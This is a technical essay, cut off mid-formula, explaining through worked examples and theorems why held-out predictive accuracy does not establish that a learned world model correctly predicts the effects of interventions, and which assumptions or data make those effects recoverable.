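# Does predictive accuracy show that a learned world model answers interventional questions correctly?

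## World models, prediction and intervention

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment, such as a kitchen, a computer game or a hospital ward, will change. It may predict video frames, numbers or a latent state, which is a set of variables the model infers from its raw observations, such as the positions of the objects in a picture. Engineers want world models mainly for planning. A robot that can predict the results of several movements does not have to try them all in the real world.

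The idea of a world model predates the term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. In 1990 Richard Sutton applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. His Dyna architecture combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

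The term has since spread. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which a world model predicts the consequences of chosen actions so that an agent can plan with it, from a broad sense that covers any model that predicts or generates future states, even if no one uses it for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a still broader definition, which includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

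Recent product announcements tend to use "world model" in the broad sense. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. Runway (2025), in *Introducing GWM-1*, defines a world model as a system that represents an environment internally and simulates future events in it. Users can steer Runway's simulation by camera pose, robot command or sound. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a simulator that users explore in real time. A steerable system is a world model in the narrow sense only to the extent that it shows what a command would really have caused, although steering alone can make it look like one.

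### Predicting more data of the same kind

Developers usually judge a world model by its held-out accuracy, which is how well it predicts data set aside before training. This test catches memorisation, because a model that has merely stored its training examples does badly on new ones. As the held-out set grows, the measured error approaches the average error under the true distribution of the data, which Yu (2026) calls the population risk in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. At most, such a test can show that a model has the lowest possible population risk.

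The data depend on how whoever produced them chose their actions. The rule they followed is called the behaviour policy. It may belong to a human driver, a doctor, a person steering a robot arm remotely, or an earlier version of the agent itself, and researchers often do not know it. The support of the data is the set of situations and actions that occur with positive probability under this policy. In practice, positive probability is too weak a standard, since one example in a million teaches a model very little. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines support with a small threshold on how often an action appears in a given state.

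Held-out accuracy measures how well a model fits the observational distribution, which gives the probabilities of different observations when nobody outside the system intervenes. That system includes the behaviour policy, which chose the actions in the data. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) state in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that a well-trained model should predict a new case accurately if the process that generates the data has not changed. A planning agent changes that process because it seldom picks actions for the same reasons as the driver or doctor whose actions were recorded.

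### Setting a variable

The standard way to describe such a change is with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable, giving how it depends on its causes and on noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the model as having four parts: background variables from outside the model, variables inside it, a function for each variable inside it, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

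Take a constructed case. Half of the patients with some disease have a severe form and half a mild one. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild cases. Without treatment, 30% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients recover. With treatment the figures are 50% and 90%, so the treatment helps both groups. Write S for severity, A for treatment, Y for recovery and U for the background factors:

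- S = f(U₁)
- A = g(S, U₂)
- Y = h(S, A, U₃)

The equation for A is the doctors' behaviour policy. An intervention, written with the do-operator, sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. To compute the result of do(A = 1), one replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. This assumes that the intervention does not alter those equations, which may be false. If a health authority treated everyone, for example, it might run short of nurses, and the recovery equation would then change.

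The severity of a patient's illness is a confounder here because it influences both the action and its outcome. Any model that does not observe severity will therefore misestimate the action's effect.

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 225 | 50 | 15 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 270 | 500 | 375 |

A model trained on enough records that list treatment and recovery but not severity will predict a recovery probability of 0.54 for treated patients and 0.75 for untreated ones. Both probabilities are correct, and they will stay correct on any held-out sample from the same hospitals. But a planner that uses the difference between them as the effect of treatment will estimate that treatment lowers the probability of recovery by 21 percentage points.

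Setting treatment gives different recovery rates. If everyone receives it, the rate is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.70. If nobody does, it is the average of 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55, so treatment raises recovery by 15 percentage points. The model predicts held-out data exactly but gets the sign of this effect wrong, because nine in ten treated patients in its data were severe cases, compared with one in ten untreated patients.

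More held-out testing would, if anything, make the problem worse, because choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would mean discarding the one that is suitable for planning. On the hospital records, the misleading pair of numbers has a mean squared error of 0.218. The pair that gives the true effects of treating and not treating has an error of 0.251, slightly worse than predicting 0.5 for every patient.

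A harmful drug can also look beneficial in observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which people who take a drug survive with probability 0.74, compared with 0.32 for everyone else. Yet the survival probability would be 0.25 if everyone were given the drug and 0.40 if no one were. The drug looks beneficial because doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only naturally resistant patients develop, and most of those patients survive anyway.

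A planner needs a model with interventional validity, meaning that its predictions under a stated set of interventions match what those interventions actually produce. The set has to be stated because a model can be right about some interventions and wrong about others. Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts when nobody intervenes. Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in the causal hierarchy theorem, that data from that case alone almost never determine what interventions would produce. With extra knowledge, the data can be enough. For example, a model that did record severity could recover 0.70 and 0.55 by averaging over the two groups in their true proportions, which is called adjustment.

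### Seeing, setting and looking back

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts questions about cause and effect into three kinds. The example of the patients can illustrate each one.

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the probability of recovery when treatment is observed. A clerk who learns from a file that a patient received treatment should put the chance of recovery at this value, 0.54, because the treatment is evidence that the case was severe.

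If A is set to 1 for everybody, the probability that Y = 1 is P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.70. Treatment is no evidence of severity here, because everybody gets it. The note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives a similar example from business, in which we cannot tell from sales records alone what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers will change their behaviour.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular past episode had A differed. For example, would treatment have saved a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover? Knowing the exact recovery rates, 30% for untreated severe patients and 50% for treated ones, is not enough to answer this. If treatment never harms anyone, then of every 100 severe patients, the 30 who would recover without it also recover with it, and it saves 20 of the other 70. The probability that it would have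 saved this patient is then 20/70, or about 0.29. But if treatment cures 50 of those 70 and kills the 30 who would have recovered without it, the recovery rates are the same and the probability is 50/70, or about 0.71. No ordinary trial can distinguish these cases, because each patient in it is either treated or untreated.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet to distinguish interventional from counterfactual questions. Somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. The average effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero, since each wins half the time. Yet if you had called tails on that flip, you would be $10,000 richer. Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, discuss how a diet would affect people who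 would naturally have chosen another. This effect can be sampled with an unusual form of randomisation that also takes account of what each person would have chosen.

An agent deciding what to do next only needs to answer the interventional question of what would happen if it took a given action. Yu and colleagues point out that the word "counterfactual" in papers on world models often refers to this question, the effect of an alternative action, rather than to how a specific past episode would have gone had the agent acted differently.

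### Why an action input is not enough

A video predictor with no action input cannot compare actions, because it has to average over whatever the people in its training data tended to do. Yu proves that some error must remain whenever different actions lead to different outcomes. Adding the action as an input is necessary for planning, and many developers do it, but in Yu's words, a predictor of outcomes from histories and actions "is not automatically an interventional world model". The model of the patients is an example, since its only input was the treatment, which is an action.

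Confounding is one reason, and it can arise even in data from an agent's own behavior. Rezende and colleagues describe an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns nothing. The agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. It then fits a model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone, leaving out the observation of the bear, as some models do to save computation. For "visit the forest, then hug", the model predicts a reward near 1, because nearly every hug in the data went to a teddy. An agent that hugged whichever bear it met would average only 0.25. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, that is the better choice, because even an agent that looks before it hugs averages only 0.5 in the forest. A planner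 that uses the model goes to the forest anyway.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that when an agent learns online, from its own interaction with the environment, conditional probabilities are causal. It concludes that causal modelling has most to offer offline, where an agent typically learns from the experience of others. The argument holds if the model takes in everything the agent's choices depended on. If the model leaves something out, data from the agent's own past behaviour are confounded, just as another agent's demonstrations would be. This happens in the forest example, where all the data came from the agent's own experience but the model leaves out the bear.

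Expert demonstrations are especially prone to this problem because experts act on knowledge that the model may lack. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which and always opens the right one. A model that learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results, without the expert's knowledge, predicts a prize with certainty after either choice, but an agent that uses the model to pick a box gets the prize only half the time. If the model also observes where the prize is, it makes the same prediction whether a choice is observed or set by intervention.

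Missing support is a separate failure that can occur without any confounder. Suppose the doctors had treated every severe patient and no mild one. Even with a full record of severity, a model would have no data on treated mild cases, and its predictions for them would depend on how it happens to extrapolate. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes a related degeneration in models trained on logged behaviour. If the behaviour policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the state alone is enough to predict what comes next, so a model can fit the data well while ignoring its action input. Held-out data from the same policy will not expose this fault. A planner may well encounter it, because searching for the best action can lead to actions outside the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learned value estimates may be unreliable for such actions.

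*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) presents a realistic but hypothetical example from medicine, in which a hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth and reserves the therapy for patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the new rule withdraws treatment from the patients who benefited from it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its predictions separate the two groups even better than before. The paper's analysis applies to any hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and whose records therefore contain no comparison between treated and untreated patients.

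An action-conditioned model can still answer interventional questions correctly. Yu and colleagues give three conditions under which its predictions match the effects of setting the action: the recorded outcome of an action is the one that setting the action would have produced; given the recorded history, the choice of action carries no further information about the possible outcomes; and every action under consideration has positive probability in the data. They judge that fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots can meet these conditions, provided the log contains everything the controller used. They are less hopeful about learning world models from videos of people, an increasingly popular practice. The actions in those videos were not recorded, so another learned model has to infer them from the frames, which introduces errors, and the videos don't show everything the person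 knew when choosing to act.

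## Proofs that observational data do not settle interventional questions

Several theorems show that the difficulty is general, not peculiar to the invented examples of the hospital, the forest and the boxes. Most of the proofs construct two worlds that produce identical observational data but respond differently to an intervention. Someone who has only the data cannot tell which world it came from, and a model that predicts held-out data perfectly in one world also does so in the other.

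### Two pairs of worlds

Yu constructs two such pairs. Each has one action, A, and one outcome, Y, and both take the value 0 or 1.

In the simpler pair of worlds, the behaviour policy always picks A = 0, and Y is then always 0. Setting A = 1 would lead to Y = 0 in one world and Y = 1 in the other, so P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Every record in both worlds is A = 0, Y = 0, so no number of records can show which value is correct.

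In the other pair of worlds, the demonstrator sees the result of a coin flip, Z, that is hidden from the model. The demonstrator always sets A = Z, so each action appears in half of the records. The outcome equals the action in one world (Y = A) and the coin flip in the other (Y = Z), where the action has no effect.

| Coin Z | Recorded A | Recorded Y | Y after do(A = 1), if Y = A | Y after do(A = 1), if Y = Z |
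|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The records are the same in both worlds, but P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 1 if the outcome copies the action and 1/2 if it copies the coin. A model trained on the records will predict Y = 1 whenever A = 1. It will make no held-out errors in either world, but when an agent sets A = 1 in the world where Y = Z, this prediction will be wrong half the time.

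Fixing this would require recording the coin and having the demonstrator sometimes depart from it. If the demonstrator always followed the coin, the records would still lack the case in which A = 1 and Z = 0, where the two worlds differ, just as medical records lack treated mild cases if doctors treat only severe ones.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The general result is the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues treat Pearl's three kinds of question (observational, interventional and counterfactual) as layers. For a given system, a layer "collapses" to the one below if every structural causal model that matches the system on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If the interventional layer collapsed to the observational one, any model that fit the observations perfectly would answer every interventional question correctly, and developers could safely rely on held-out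 accuracy. The theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no layer collapses.

The theorem covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. A finite list of probabilities captures everything such a system implies about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, so one can picture each system as a point in a finite-dimensional space. "Almost all" means that the systems in which some layer collapses form a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of being one of them.

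An event with probability zero can still happen, as a dart can land on a line. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which X is a coin flip and Y copies X. Experiments on that system settle every counterfactual question about it.

Exceptions of this kind exist only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. A planner needs the step from observations to interventions, which has no exceptions because for every structural causal model there is another with the same observational distribution and different responses to some intervention. If the variables in a system depend on each other, the other model can be one in which a single hidden factor affects all the variables and they don't affect each other.

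If the variables are independent, a rival model is harder to construct. Let U₁ and U₂ be two fair coins. In the first model, U₁ decides who gets a treatment and U₂ decides who recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, patients get the treatment if the coins match. They recover if U₁ = 1, or if they are treated and U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1. Without intervention, this last case never occurs, because patients whose coins differ are not treated. Both models therefore produce each combination of treatment and recovery a quarter of the time. But if a doctor treats everyone, the probability of recovery stays at 1/2 in the first model and rises to 3/4 in the second. Independence in observational data therefore does not prove that a treatment has no effect.

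This shows that observations never settle all interventional questions, but leaves open whether they settle the interesting ones. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for sequences of actions, which is closer to planning. A digital twin is a simulator of a real process, such as a patient's physiology, that people use to compare possible actions. Unless the people in the data followed a given sequence of actions with probability one, the data alone do not identify what that sequence would produce. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same problem in Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts over many steps. It adds that the results of interventions also do not determine what one would observe without them.

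### Larger networks

Neural networks can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically whether a large enough network, trained on enough data, would therefore learn the true causes. It defines a neural causal model, which is a structural causal model with a neural network in place of each equation. The noise consists of random numbers between 0 and 1, and several variables may share the same random number, which lets the model represent hidden confounders.

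"The Causal-Neural Connection" (Xia et al., 2021) proves that for every structural causal model there is a neural causal model that matches it exactly on observations, interventions and counterfactuals, so the networks can always represent the true system. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem still holds for neural causal models. For all systems outside a set of measure zero, some neural causal models fit the observations perfectly but get the interventions wrong.

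These two results are compatible because training on observations optimizes only the fit to observations. Many settings of the weights achieve the best possible fit, and they imply different answers about interventions. A bigger network can bring the held-out error closer to its minimum, but it does not help choose among the settings that reach that minimum. Xia and colleagues then restrict the choice with a causal diagram, which shows which variables may affect which others. This information comes from outside the data.

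### Assumptions that observations cannot confirm

If the data are not enough, a developer has to make an assumption and would want to check it. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, study when this is possible. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of statistical tests rarely accepts it when it is false and, as the data grow, becomes practically certain to accept it when it is true. Earlier work had shown that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets in a certain topology, a mathematical structure that specifies which probability distributions are close to each other.

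This gives a third version of the hierarchy theorem, which does not depend on a choice of measure and also covers systems with infinitely many variables, such as time series. Observations again never determine all interventions. The systems in which experiments determine all counterfactuals form a meagre set in the topological sense. This set contains no nonempty open set, so nobody could verify that a system belongs to it, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment.

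If an assumption is strong enough for observational data to settle every intervention, those data cannot confirm it. Among the systems that fit the observations, the assumption can admit only those that respond to interventions in the same way. But there is always another system that produces the same observations and responds differently, and the assumption is false of that system. No test on observational data can distinguish it from a system that satisfies the assumption. Data can sometimes refute such an assumption. For example, an assumed diagram may imply that two variables are independent when the records show a strong correlation.

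Ibeling and Icard compare their results to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that ordinary prediction also needs assumptions. A developer who makes a bad assumption about prediction will usually discover it by testing on held-out data, but a model that relies on a bad assumption about what an intervention would do can still predict held-out data from the same source perfectly.

### What ignorance costs

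An agent could be wrong about interventions and still choose well, so Yu also measures regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best available policy. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one, and the demonstrator never tried it. A learner that has seen only the demonstrations must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. If it picks action 1 with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the good world and p/2 in the bad one. Its worst-case regret is smallest at p = 1/2, where regret is 1/4 in both worlds. A learner that copies the demonstrator always picks action 0, so its regret in the good world is 1/2.

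After a single trial of action 1, the agent knows which world it is in and can have zero regret from then on. But the trial itself adds a regret of 1/2 in the bad world. In a hospital or on a road, the data may lack the action because of that potential loss.

One trial is enough here because the payoffs involve no chance. In the hidden-coin pair, an agent that sets A = 1 once and sees Y = 1 learns little, because this would happen half the time even if the action did nothing. In the world where Y = Z, the probability of ten such results in a row is 1 in 1,024.

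Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much information about interventions can be missing from observational data. For example, a system might have a switch that is on or off at random and two rows of ten lights. In the data, the switch and all the lights are always on together or off together. Each back light may or may not depend on each front light, so there are 100 possible connections and 2¹⁰⁰ different systems. Forcing a front light off always turns off the back lights that depend on it, while the others are still on half the time. The observations contain no information about which connections exist, but ten experiments, one for each front light and each repeated often enough, reveal them all.

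### The observational floor

Emadi's lights are an extreme case because the data contain only two patterns. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that applies to richer data. They aim to certify models by intervening on the real system, and their theorem shows why they could not do so by observation alone.

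The proofs assume that the learner already knows which variables directly affect which. It only has to learn a table for each variable, with one cell for every combination of values that the variable's causes can take. In the simplest case, with binary variables and no noise, each record fills in the cells for the combinations it contains. If m cells are still empty, there are 2ᵐ ways to complete the tables, and all of them fit the data perfectly.

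Some cells are empty because their combination of values is rare, and more data will fill them. Others will stay empty however many records the learner collects, because their combination never occurs unless somebody intervenes.

A model's interventional risk is the share of permitted interventions for which its answer differs from the true one. By the theorem, for any learner that uses only observations, there is some system consistent with the data for which its expected risk is at least half of the largest disagreement between two consistent systems. The proof considers two systems that both fit the data and disagree on, say, 40% of the interventions. The learner receives the same data from either system, so it produces the same model. Wherever the systems disagree, the model's answer is wrong for at least one of them. Its risks for the two systems therefore add up to at least 40%, so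 at least one of those risks is 20% or more.

More records do not lower the floor once the data have filled every cell they can fill. Held-out tests cannot expose the problem because the held-out records miss the same cells. The floor is zero, however, if no permitted intervention makes the answer depend on an empty cell. This is the case for an agent whose actions keep the system within combinations of values that appear in the data.

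Khanzadeh and colleagues illustrate the floor with pictures of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, the left if it is below 5 and the right otherwise. The task is to determine whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour gave the same answer for every picture. Convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 pictures made no errors on held-out pictures. But they had learned to use colour, so when the researchers edited one digit at a time, for instance by recolouring it, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26% of the edits, as often as the colour rule's do.

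Nothing in the pictures gives a reason to prefer shape over colour, so it would be unfair to call this simply a mistake. The two rules disagree on 26% of edits, so any learner that sees only such pictures must have an average error of at least 13% under at least one of them. The researchers then gave one digit in ten a random colour, so that the training data included mismatches. More data now helped, and the networks' disagreement with the shape rule fell to 3%.

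### Learners with good prior assumptions

All these results concern either learners that make no assumptions or the worst case among the worlds that fit the data. A real system need not be the worst case, and developers often know a great deal about it. Bareinboim and colleagues caution that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general.

In Yu's example of the untried action, suppose the learner has good reason to think the good world is nine times as likely as the bad one. It will pick action 1, and its expected regret will be 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 instead of 1/4. This improvement comes entirely from the prior. Both worlds give the records the same probability, so a learner that updates correctly will still hold nine-to-one odds after a million demonstrations. If the reasoning behind the prior was faulty and the world is the bad one, the learner's regret will be 1/2, and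 no held-out test will reveal the mistake.

Prior knowledge makes some rival worlds implausible. A single hidden factor could in principle drive every object on a robot's table so that pushing a cup only seems to move it, but nobody needs to take this seriously. It is much more plausible that a doctor noticed something about a patient and did not write it down. How much weight the theorems deserve in a given case therefore depends on how plausible the rival worlds are.

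Emadi calculates how much some standard assumptions help. The observations determine the effect of every intervention if the learner knows which variables directly affect which, there are no hidden common causes, and every combination of values occurs with positive probability (full support). The learner in the observational floor theorem also knows which variables directly affect which, but it fails because some combinations never occur. If the learner does not know these connections, the data can leave much about the effects of interventions undetermined, even with full support and no hidden common causes. For nearly every distribution with full support, each causal ordering of the variables gives a different system that fits the data, and ten variables have about 3.6 million orderings. With hidden common causes, the missing information can grow with the number of variables even when the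 learner knows the causal diagram.

Averaging over possible worlds does not remove the problem unless the average gives more weight to the right ones. If every wiring of Emadi's lights is equally likely, the probability that a given back light is off after a given front light is forced off has an equal chance of being 1/2 or 1. Any learner that has only observations will err by at least 1/4 on average. Architecture and training do bias neural networks towards some solutions, but in the digit pictures that bias was towards using colour.

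### When the data leave a range

An effect that the data do not identify need not be completely unknown. The econometrician Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to bound it. Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction q of the people in the data took action a, and that their average outcome was m. If everyone had taken action a, these people would have had the same outcomes as before, and the outcomes of the rest would have been somewhere between 0 and 1. Hence

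q·m ≤ E[Y | do(A = a)] ≤ q·m + (1 − q).

The range has width 1 − q and holds however badly the data are confounded. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow such a range without further assumptions, because each endpoint is the true value in some possible world that fits the data.

Yu's hidden-coin worlds are an example. Half of the records have A = 1, and all of those have Y = 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) lies between 1/2 and 1. For A = 0 the range is 0 to 1/2. The two worlds give the endpoints of each range. An agent that wants Y = 1 should choose A = 1 even though the size of the effect is unknown, because A = 1 does at least as well as A = 0 in every world consistent with the data. In the missing-action pair q is 0, so the range for the untried action is 0 to 1.

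For the hospital patients, the recovery rate lies between 0.27 and 0.77 if everyone gets the treatment and between 0.375 and 0.875 if no one does, so the data do not show which policy is better. With only two actions, the range of possible differences between their success rates is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. Without further assumptions, observational data can therefore at best show that an action does no harm on average, but cannot show that it helps.

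The width of the range depends on how common the action was. If drivers in some situation brake 95% of the time, the data narrow the average result of braking to a range 0.05 wide, even if the drivers had reasons that nobody recorded. The range for not braking is 0.95 wide. Predictive accuracy is therefore most informative about the effects of actions that people nearly always took, but a planner designed to improve on their choices will mostly need to evaluate other actions.

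Plans with many steps give wider ranges, because q is then the probability of the whole sequence. If the people in the data had an even chance of matching the plan at each of ten steps, q is 1/1,024 and the range is almost as wide as it could be. Cornish and colleagues narrow the range by looking only at cases that developed in a certain way. For example, a sequence of treatments that is rare among all patients may be common among those whose blood pressure fell after the first dose. This gave much more informative ranges when they tested a physiology simulator on the records of intensive-care patients.

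The range is meant to catch faulty simulators. If a simulator's average prediction for an action falls outside the range, the simulator is wrong, whatever the confounding, but a prediction inside the range doesn't show that the simulator is right. This is a useful check on a model built from physiological theory, but it cannot detect a confounded model that fits the data perfectly, because such a model predicts m for action a, and m always lies inside the range. For example, the hospital model that put recovery at 0.54 with treatment and 0.75 without it would pass.

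## Assumptions and data that make interventional answers recoverable

A developer who knows how people chose the actions in the data, or who can choose some actions at random, has an advantage over the learners in these proofs. A model that predicts well can then also answer interventional questions correctly. In the simplest case, the data already record every variable that matters, as the hospital's files would if they included severity.

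### Consistency, exchangeability and positivity

Three conditions are enough in that case. The first, consistency, means that the recorded outcome of an action is the outcome that setting the action would have produced. It fails when one label covers several actions. If "treated" means a high dose for some patients and a low dose for others, "what if everyone were treated?" has no single answer. A robot's log can have the same problem if it records the commanded movement when a safety controller carried out a slower one.

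Exchangeability, or "no unmeasured confounding", means that among patients with the same recorded severity, the treated and the untreated would have fared equally well under the same treatment. It fails if doctors also base treatment on something the files omit. Positivity means that every action under consideration had a positive probability in every recorded group.

Each condition justifies one step in a short calculation. Let Y₁ be the outcome a patient would have if treated.

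P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = Σₛ P(S = s) · P(Y₁ = 1 | S = s)

= Σₛ P(S = s) · P(Y₁ = 1 | S = s, A = 1)

= Σₛ P(S = s) · P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1)

Exchangeability justifies the second line, which restricts the calculation to treated patients. Consistency justifies the third, which replaces the hypothetical outcome with the recorded one. Positivity ensures that each group contains treated patients, since the last expression would otherwise be undefined.

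With the hospital's figures, the last line gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 with treatment, and the same steps give 0.55 without it. The model without severity gave 0.54 for treated patients because it in effect used weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5.

Weighting the records gives the same answer. Severe patients had a 0.9 chance of treatment, so each treated one counts 1/0.9 times. Mild patients had a 0.1 chance, so each treated one counts ten times. The 225 recoveries among treated severe patients become 250, and the 45 among treated mild patients become 450, for a total of 700 per 1,000 patients. This method requires a model of how doctors choose treatment but doesn't require a model of recovery. If doctors treated only one in a thousand mild patients, each treated one would count a thousand times, and a single recovery by chance could change the estimate substantially. Lecture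 notes from Oxford's statistics department, *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions*, therefore describe a stricter version of positivity, in which the probability of treatment stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

Yu and colleagues gave these conditions for action-conditioned world models, with the recorded history in place of severity. A planner usually knows the current history, so it does not need to average over histories. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the same conditions for a model that predicts a latent state, and call its output "only a predictive conditional" when the conditions fail.

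Recovering interventional answers also depends on how developers use the model. Some robot controllers predict a likely future and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu proves that, with exact training and sampling, such a controller only reproduces the demonstrator's recorded pattern of choices. To compare actions, it has to fix each candidate action and predict what follows.

Positivity is the only one of the three conditions that we can check directly, by counting how often each action occurs in each group. Consistency depends on how people made the log. No amount of observational data can confirm exchangeability, as the hidden-coin worlds showed.

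### Randomised actions

Randomisation makes exchangeability true by design. If a coin decides who gets treatment, 250 severe and 250 mild patients per thousand receive it. Of these, 125 severe and 225 mild patients recover, a rate of 350/500 = 0.70. Among the untreated, 75 severe and 200 mild patients recover, a rate of 275/500 = 0.55. A model trained on these data learns the correct recovery rates even if it does not observe severity, and its held-out accuracy measures how well it predicts the results of the two actions.

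The probability of treatment may also depend on recorded variables, as long as the model takes them as inputs. But adding randomness to a policy does not remove confounding by itself. The doctors in the example already treat some but not all patients in both groups, and a model that omits severity still gets the sign of the effect wrong. Knowing which decisions were random would help. If the hospital assigned a tenth of its patients by coin flip and marked their files, those files alone would give 0.70 and 0.55.

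### A known causal diagram

Sometimes researchers can't record the confounder or randomise the action, but they know how the action works. Suppose the hospital's files omit severity but record inflammation, and the drug helps only by reducing inflammation. Inflammation falls in 80% of treated and 20% of untreated patients, regardless of severity. When it falls, 50% of severe and 90% of mild patients recover. When it doesn't, 30% of severe and 80% of mild patients recover.

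With the doctors' usual habits, 50% of treated and 77% of untreated patients recover, so the drug again looks harmful. The true rates are 67% if everyone is treated and 58% if no one is. The files are enough to calculate them:

- Severity does not influence inflammation, so the recorded rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are the drug's real effect on it.
- Among patients whose inflammation fell, 54% of the treated and 86% of the untreated recovered. Half of all patients receive treatment, so the average is 0.70. Among the others the rates are 35% and 75%, which average 0.55.
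- Treating everyone therefore gives 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.67, and treating no one gives 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.58.

Statisticians call this front-door adjustment. It depends on a causal diagram in which the drug has no other route to recovery and severity has no direct effect on inflammation. If either assumption is false, the answer may be wrong, and testing on held-out data may not reveal the error.

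Other diagrams allow other calculations, and some allow none. Xia and colleagues automate the test of whether an effect can be calculated, using neural causal models wired according to the diagram. They train two models to fit the data, one while making the effect as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. If both models produce the same value, the diagram and the data determine the effect, and that value is the estimate. If the values differ, the diagram does not contain enough information. Xia and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and perfect training this test is always correct.

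### Proxies for a hidden confounder

A hospital that does not record severity may still record indirect measures of it. Suppose that a temperature reading and a blood test each indicate the true severity in 80% of patients, that their errors are independent, and that neither influences treatment or recovery. Adjusting for temperature as if it were severity gives recovery rates of 0.57 with treatment and 0.72 without, so the estimated effect still has the wrong sign.

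Using both signs together removes the bias. The analyst gives each of the two temperature readings a score, chosen so that the average score among treated patients equals their recovery rate, both for those whose blood test indicates severe disease and for those whose test indicates mild disease. Solving these two equations gives 0.37 for a "severe" temperature reading and 1.03 for a "mild" one. The scores are not probabilities, so they can exceed 1. Half of all patients have each temperature reading, so the average score across all patients is 0.70, the true recovery rate if everyone is treated. The same steps for untreated patients give 0.55.

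The method works because the blood test is related to temperature and recovery only through severity. Scores that match the recovery rates for both test results must therefore also match the recovery rates for both levels of severity. If the blood test were pure noise, the two equations would be identical, so they would have no unique solution. A matrix of probabilities linking the proxies must be invertible. If the proxies are weak, this matrix is nearly singular, and small sampling errors cause large errors in the answer.

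*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) extends this approach to agents that act over many steps while a hidden context influences the expert's actions, the rewards and the next states. The method recovers the expected rewards from proxies in the recorded trajectories, but its transition model is still an average over the contexts in which the expert took each action. If the context affects the next state, that average has the same kind of bias as the 0.54 in the hospital example, so the planner may predict the wrong states even with corrected rewards.

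### How much accuracy carries over

Even without confounding, a model can be accurate on the data and inaccurate for the actions a planner cares about. The possible gap depends on how often the data contain those actions. Let p(a) be the frequency of action a in the data, q(a) its frequency in an interventional test on the same mix of situations, and e(a) the model's average error for it. Then

interventional error = Σₐ q(a)·e(a) = Σₐ [q(a)/p(a)]·p(a)·e(a) ≤ C × held-out error,

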